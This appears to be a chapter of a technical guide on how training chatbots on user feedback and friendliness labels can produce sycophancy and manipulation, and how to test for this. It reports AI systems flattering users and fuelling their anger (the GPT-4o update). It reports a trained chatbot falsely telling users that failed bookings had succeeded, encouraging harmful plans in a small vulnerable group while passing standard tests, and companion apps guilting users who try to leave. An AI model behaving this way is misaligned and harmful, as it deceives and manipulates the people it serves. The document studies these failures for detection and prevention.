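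|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any further message | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies to elicit joy halved the share that were controversial, while choosing them to draw any further message raised that share by nearly half. The researchers suggest that provoking people is one way to get them to answer. Crowdworkers most liked the replies chosen to draw 20 words, even though more of those replies were unfriendly, so a test of overall preference would have missed the unfriendliness.

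The changes in unfriendliness are less certain. The percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 replies per row, so the rise from 9% to 12.5% would be only seven replies. The drop to 6% may have little to do with the users' reactions, because a control that picked the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability also lowered the unfriendly share, to 7%. The same control left 16% of replies controversial, so the effect of aiming for joy on controversy seems real.

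Pang, Roller and colleagues also used classifiers to try to predict how many more messages or words a user would send. In the 2023 version of their paper, these classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would score 50%, and the researchers dropped them. It is apparently hard to predict from a single reply how long a conversation will last, so total length is a poor label for that reply.

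Positive reactions were the safer choice in this experiment, but the researchers didn't measure whether the replies were true or agreed with users' mistakes. They also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects such as injustice.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

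In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

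In the earlier example with four friendliness scores, training likewise favoured a wrong reply when the bonus for being correct was too small. OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted its rewards. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report training a version without the votes, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy they caused.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

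The A/B test was a weak check on this mistake because OpenAI's A/B tests measure votes, preferences between replies and how much people use the product. If training has taught a model to win votes by agreeing, a test that counts votes will probably make it look better. A developer who trains on users' reactions needs a test based on something else, such as whether the model corrects false claims.

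OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with personality, reliability or deception to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates. In its April post, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

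*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considers users' votes useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views allow using votes to find replies for annotators to examine, which seems safer than using them directly as a reward.

### How people rate sycophantic advice

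Votes favour flattery if people think flattering advice is better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*). In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns, and half of them talked to a sycophantic version.

According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers made the two versions of the chatbot by instructing GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on scales of about seven points, after talking to the sycophantic version.

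| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.03 |
| I'm willing to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| The replies were high quality | +0.46 |
| The chatbot is capable and reliable | +0.43 |
| The chatbot is moral and sincere | +0.45 |
| I'd use it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise, and often described it as objective or fair. A developer who used these ratings as labels would reward the sycophantic replies.

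In another of the experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The researchers varied the tone separately from the verdict, so a reply could be friendly or machine-like whether or not it took the user's side. The verdict affected how right people felt and how highly they rated the reply, but the tone had no significant effect on either. This is good evidence that people can rate a reply highly for agreeing with them even if it isn't warm, and that making a sycophantic reply sound colder won't make it less persuasive.

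The experiments compared sycophantic replies only with replies that disapproved of what the user had done. They show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that people prefer approval to a tactful answer that takes both sides seriously. The researchers did not include a neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Chatbots already in use give plenty of approval. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

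### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot trained on simulated users' reactions can learn to treat some users very differently from others, rather than flattering everyone a little. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, hold thousands of conversations with users played by other language models, which also supplied the feedback. They then trained it with KTO, a method that suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single replies marked good or bad. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

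Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users their booking had succeeded, because users rated the chatbot before they could find out the truth. When users wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, it learned to encourage them. The researchers got similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

In those tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only some users reward it. Background information in the prompt implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when the vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

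The average reward shows why so small a group can matter:

$$\bar r = 0.98\, r_{\text{others}} + 0.02\, r_{\text{vulnerable}}$$

If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can raise the second term without lowering the first. If it couldn't tell them apart, encouraging everyone would lose far more reward than it gained. The background information works like the label in conditioning, although nobody intended it as one.

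Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this helped little in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up most of the data. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

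Standard tests missed much of the harm. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. Developers have to test the chatbot with users who resemble the vulnerable ones in the training data to find this kind of problem.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would reward harmful advice. It shows what training on such feedback can produce, but not how often real thumbs-up votes have this effect. Real users may also be harder to tell apart, although a chatbot with a long memory of each user would have more information to use.

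### Emotion that overrides a user's choice

A chatbot can express emotion without manipulating anyone. If a baker says he wants to leave a conversation, the reply "Goodbye, I've enjoyed hearing about your bread" is warm and leaves him free to go, while "Please don't leave, I need you!" uses emotion to pressure him into staying. A label such as "affectionate" could apply to both replies, because it describes the emotion and not its purpose. Pressure isn't always against a user's interest, since a chatbot might reasonably urge someone in danger to stay until they've contacted a crisis line.

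Goodbyes are a useful test because the user has just said they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. The researchers used GPT-4o to pose as a user, exchange four messages with the app's chatbot, and then send a goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and labelled them for six tactics, such as guilt, ignoring the goodbye, and hinting at something the user would miss.

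They found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of the tactics.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with their own companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting.

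| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
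| A role-played grab of the user's arm, with "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

If a developer labelled replies by how much longer the user stayed, every manipulative reply in this study would score higher than the polite one. The researchers found that curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

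Complaints might not expose the most effective tactic. In a further experiment, the guilt-inducing and physically restraining replies made people more likely than a neutral reply did to say they would stop using the app, but the "one more thing" reply did not.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps behave this way because of training for engagement, the developers' prompts or an unplanned effect of fine-tuning. The companies have a commercial motive to keep people talking, but that isn't evidence of how they trained their models. Some of the popular characters the researchers chatted with on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai may also have had instructions to be possessive. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, but it may differ from the others in its model and prompts as well as its purpose. Separating these causes would require testing the same model with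 and without its character instructions, and before and after training on users' reactions.

### What the law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

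The ban applies to selling, supplying or using such a system, so training on thumbs-up votes isn't illegal in itself. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the manipulative goodbyes fit the Act's description. However, an extra minute of conversation would probably not count as significant harm, though encouraging a user to take drugs might. Under the Act's preamble, a provider need not have intended the harm, but it is less clear when a technique that a model learned from votes counts as "purposefully" manipulative.

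Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. A chatbot that learned to target lonely teenagers could fall under this rule. The list doesn't include gullibility, the trait in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

China's rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect in July 2026, address companion chatbots more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal. It required emotional companions to stop when a user asked to leave, which would rule out most of the goodbyes in the table. It also required separate consent before a provider trained a model on users' interactions, which could cover many of the labels described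 here. The final wording of these provisions may differ from the draft.

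## Testing what the trained model learned from the labels

After training, a developer needs to know whether the chatbot's tone changed, whether the labels caused the change, and what else changed. Comparing the chatbot's replies with those of other versions can answer all three questions. A developer who can read the model's activations can also check whether training shifted them towards a trait such as sycophancy.

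### Whether the tone changed

The most direct test is to show people two replies to the same message, one from before training and one from after, and ask which is friendlier. This is too slow to repeat throughout training, so developers also need an automatic measure.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure warmth by asking who would be likely to say the reply. They put phrases such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said" in front of it, and use GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each combination. The warm speakers are a friend, lover, mentor and idol, and the cold ones are a stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator. For a reply $s$, the score is

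$$T(s) = \log \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{warm}} P(\text{“The } w \text{ said”} + s)}{\sum_{c \in \text{cold}} P(\text{“The } c \text{ said”} + s)}$$

If the warm versions are twice as probable in total, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Only the first 300 characters count, so a reply that opens warmly and then turns dismissive can still score well.

To validate the measure, four students labelled 120 texts as warm or cold. Half were chatbot replies and half came from the web. Texts that most of the students called warm scored clearly higher on average. But the students agreed only moderately, and they knew the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of warmth. The score is better suited to comparing thousands of replies than to judging one.

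The score also seems to depend on topic. "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?" gets a positive score and "This election used FPTP" a negative one, though neither is especially warm or cold. Both versions of a chatbot should therefore answer the same messages. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 1,500 messages kept out of training, and separately had people confirm that the trained models sounded warmer.

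A classifier used to train the chatbot shouldn't also be used to test it. If the classifier gives higher friendliness scores to replies with exclamation marks, the chatbot will learn to use them and its scores will rise. If the scores rise but people notice no difference, the chatbot has probably learned something other than tone.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky trained a model to sound less human, using their own score for human-like tone to choose the training pairs. A fall in that score after training was therefore weak evidence that people would notice a change. Comments from people who compared the replies were more independent evidence. Some of those who preferred the original model called it "friendly" or "personable".

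### Whether the labels caused the change

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on replies labelled friendly, and its error rate on factual questions rises from 20% to 27%. To find the cause, the developer can train three more copies the same way on different data.

To train the first copy, the developer randomly shuffles the labels among the replies and again keeps the replies marked friendly. The training set stays the same size, but its replies are a random mixture of tones. The developer trains the second copy on unfriendly replies, and the third on the original friendly replies after a language model has rewritten them in a neutral tone. The table shows invented error rates for three possible causes.

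| Training data | Fine-tuning caused the errors | The content of friendly replies caused them | The friendly tone caused them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly replies | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Replies chosen with shuffled labels | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| Unfriendly replies | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| Friendly replies in a neutral tone | 27% | 27% | 20% |

The middle pattern would suggest a confound, such as friendly replies that endorse false claims. Real results would be less clear-cut, partly because a random mixture still contains some friendly replies. The Oxford experiment came closest to the last pattern, since training on cold rewrites caused little or no loss of accuracy.

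Shuffling works for the other training methods too. A conditioned chatbot trained on shuffled labels should reply the same way whether the label in the request is friendly or unfriendly. In reinforcement learning, the developer can shuffle the scores among replies to the same message. This control is worth running because, as Lambert notes, some models have improved on benchmarks when trained with random rewards, possibly because they had already seen very similar questions.

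Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky ran a similar control. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like reply, and another on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone. The second copy also became less human-like than the original model, probably because people tended to prefer less human-like replies across the whole dataset. Without this control, they would have attributed all of the first copy's change to selecting pairs by tone.

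The developer should measure tone and errors at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ibrahim and colleagues saved most of their models at eight points, from half a pass through the data to ten passes. If errors keep rising after warmth levels off, further training is doing harm with no gain in warmth. When comparing two sets of labels, the developer should choose checkpoints where the chatbots sound equally warm. Otherwise, the labels that changed the tone faster may look more harmful than they are.

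### What else changed

The developer should run the following tests on the original model, the friendly one and the controls.

| Test | Result suggesting that the label taught more than tone |
|---|---|
| Factual questions asked plainly | The friendly model makes more errors than the controls |
| The same questions with a sad remark | Its extra errors increase when the user is sad |
| The same questions with a false belief | It adopts the user's wrong answer more often |
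| The same questions with a true belief | It contradicts users who are right more often |
| Ordinary requests with no tone specified | It uses the trained tone or its stock phrases anyway |
| Word counts across many replies | Words unrelated to friendliness become more common |
| Long conversations | It repeats itself more than the controls do |

Each factual question should come with the same remark for every model. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote five sentences for each kind of remark, assigned them to questions at random, and used the same pairings for every model.

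To isolate sycophancy, the developer should subtract each model's error rate on plain questions from its error rate when the user states a false belief, as with the Oxford results. Suppose a false belief raises the original model's error rate from 20% to 35%, and the friendly model's from 27% to 46%. The gap between the models is then 11 points, but 7 of those were already there on plain questions, so only the other 4 suggest extra sycophancy.

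The results may depend on whether the chatbot reasons before it answers. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one. Qwen 2.5 7B switched to the user's answer 38% of the time when it replied directly, but 8% when it reasoned step by step. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the figure from 8% to 17%. Developers should test the chatbot in the mode its users will have.

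One sycophancy test isn't enough, because a model can improve on one topic and get worse on another. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to make Gemma 2 2B less sycophantic by retraining about 3% of the units in part of its network. Its share of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. The 50% scores are hard to interpret because each question had two possible answers, so a model choosing at random would also score 50%.

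A change in a model's tone can change its score on a general benchmark even if its ability stays the same. RewardBench tests whether a model favours the better of two answers. In one of its maths sections, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's less human-like model improved from 54% to 81% on that section and fell from 91% to 12% on an easy set of chat questions, but neither change is good evidence about its ability.

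A developer can test for leakage by sending requests that don't specify a tone, such as for computer code or a tax deadline. A conditioned chatbot also needs tests with the opposite label. If "friendly: no" still produces more cheerful openings than before training, the label hasn't confined the tone. Tracking how often a habit appears with and without the instruction, as OpenAI did with its models' mentions of goblins, shows whether the habit is spreading.

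To compare word counts, the developer has both models answer the same few thousand messages and lists the words and short phrases whose share of replies grew most. After friendliness training, the developer would expect an increase in "glad" but would need to explain one in "goblin". Some of the thousands of words compared will become more common by chance, so the developer should check the top of the list on new messages.

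A chatbot may repeat itself over a long conversation in ways that can't be seen in a single reply. To test for this, the developer can script the user's side of a 30-turn conversation, use it with every model, and count how many phrases each chatbot reuses from its earlier turns. People should then read some full transcripts to decide which repetitions are faults. The developer also needs a few conversations with real users, since a scripted user can't complain or change the subject in response to repetition.

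### How many questions to ask

Small tests often miss real changes. Suppose the original model gets 20% of questions wrong and the developer wants to detect a rise to 27.4%, about the size of the average increase in the Oxford study. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. That means the test would detect a rise of this size 80% of the time, and would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The number of questions for each model is roughly

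$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. So

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.160 + 0.199)}{0.074^2} \approx 514$$

With only 125 questions per model, the test would detect the same rise about 28% of the time.

The 514 questions have to be independent. Asking 100 questions in five wordings each doesn't count as 500, because a model that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

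The formula assumes that each model answers a separate set of questions. If both answer the same set, the developer can use McNemar's test, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. The test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose that after training, the answers to 10.4% of all questions change from right to wrong, and 3% change from wrong to right. The error rate again rises from 20% to 27.4%, but about 190 questions would be enough to detect it. If more answers changed in both directions and the overall rise stayed the same, the test would need more questions.

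It takes far more data to show that sadness makes the problem worse. Suppose the original model gets 20% of questions wrong whether or not the user is sad, but the friendly model's error rate rises from 27.4% to 31.9% when the user is sad. Detecting that extra 4.5-point increase takes about 2,850 questions for each combination of model and condition, if each combination has separate questions. Rare verbal habits need large samples too. Detecting that a phrase has spread from 0.1% to 0.3% of replies takes about 7,800 replies per model, though a program can easily count the phrase.

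Running many tests increases the risk of false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, 20 separate tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. The developer should decide in advance which results matter most and correct the rest for the number of tests.

### Persona vectors

Changes inside the model may help to explain changes in its replies. A persona vector is the kind of direction that developers use in activation steering, but for a trait such as sycophancy. Lambert describes how researchers find one. They give a language model a description of the trait, and it writes pairs of contrasting system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its absence. The model under study replies under both kinds of prompt. The researchers record its activations at one layer of the network, average them over each reply, and subtract one group's average from the other's:

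$$v = \text{mean}(a_{\text{with trait}}) - \text{mean}(a_{\text{without trait}})$$

They can then measure how far any other activation, $a$, lies in that direction. This is its projection:

$$\text{projection} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the sycophantic replies average (4, 3) and the others average (1, −1). The vector is the difference between them, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the chatbot's own reply to the baker has an activation of (1, 0), its projection is (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 0.6. If a reply in the training data has an activation of (2, 1), its projection is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.0.

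The difference of 1.4 suggests that training on this reply would make the chatbot more sycophantic. Developers can use such differences to flag training examples, and Lambert reports that this catches some examples that language-model filters miss. A developer could check a set of friendly replies against a sycophancy vector before training, then compare the trained chatbot's average projection with that of the shuffled-label version.

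Lambert also reports that the projection at the last token of the user's message predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. This may work less well for chatbots that reason at length. In the three open models that Feng, Chen and colleagues examined, the leaning towards the user's answer could change during the reasoning, so a measurement taken beforehand could miss the change.

Adding the vector during fine-tuning can also keep a model from learning the trait, for much the same reason as inoculation prompting.

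### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied a similar method to emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text to reduce confounds.

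They then added or subtracted these vectors while the model answered users who pressured it to agree. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unaltered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. Adding some of the "loving" vector made it call the paintings a "profound gift", and subtracting the same amount made it dispute the belief more bluntly.

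This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed the replies. But it doesn't show that friendly wording alone causes sycophancy. Characters in stories about love probably often reassure and accept one another, so the "loving" vector may include those behaviours as well as affection.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the finished model with its base model just before each began to reply. Later training had raised the activations for emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions, with a correlation of 0.90. A developer could make the same comparison to see whether training for a playful personality has affected ordinary requests. The activations don't show that the model feels anything, and they need careful interpretation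 because the vectors respond to the emotions of any character, including the user.

### Whether warmth and sycophancy are separable

If warmth and sycophancy had unrelated directions, a developer could increase one without affecting the other. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They had newer models answer 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, keeping the facts, advice and degree of agreement the same. An automatic review of the replies to 503 prompts that called for disagreement found none that endorsed the user's false belief at any level of warmth.

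The warmest and coldest replies were used to find a direction for warmth, and existing test questions were used to find one for sycophancy. The two directions overlapped. The table shows how often the model favoured the sycophantic or warm answer over the alternative.

| Change to the activations | Sycophantic answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
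| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, with the directions simply added | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, after correcting for the overlap | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Adding warmth didn't make the model more sycophantic, but it was already so sycophantic that there was little room for an increase. Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of its warm answers. Correcting for the overlap recovered some of them, but the model remained less warm than before. In this model, at least, the two traits are only partly separable.

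The warmth direction may also capture reply length. The researchers tried to keep the replies similar in length, but the warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. A simple classifier using only word count sorted replies into cold, neutral and warm with 48.3% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common category.

A steering direction meant to represent sycophancy may also represent ordinary agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that its sycophancy direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts. Steering a chatbot away from that direction could make it dispute true claims, so the tests need to include cases where the user is right.

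A developer can't assume that a result from one model applies to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the directions for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. Their cosine similarity was 0.84 in a Gemma model but −0.11 in a Llama model. A single "sycophancy" reading might therefore cover both kinds in the Gemma model but miss one in the Llama model.

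A trait that can be detected in a model's activations can't always be controlled by changing them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no direction that could be used to control whether two small models gave in to pushback. It also cites research in which sycophancy was detectable in several parts of a network, but steering worked only through a few components in the middle layers. Steering experiments also need a baseline for comparison, because any large change to the activations may alter the answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) therefore compares each vector with random vectors of the same strength.

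Because of these limits, a developer should use activations to decide what to test next and judge the chatbot by its replies. If friendliness training raises the sycophancy projection but the chatbot still corrects false claims, the developer should try harder cases, such as a distressed user who repeats a false claim after the chatbot corrects it.
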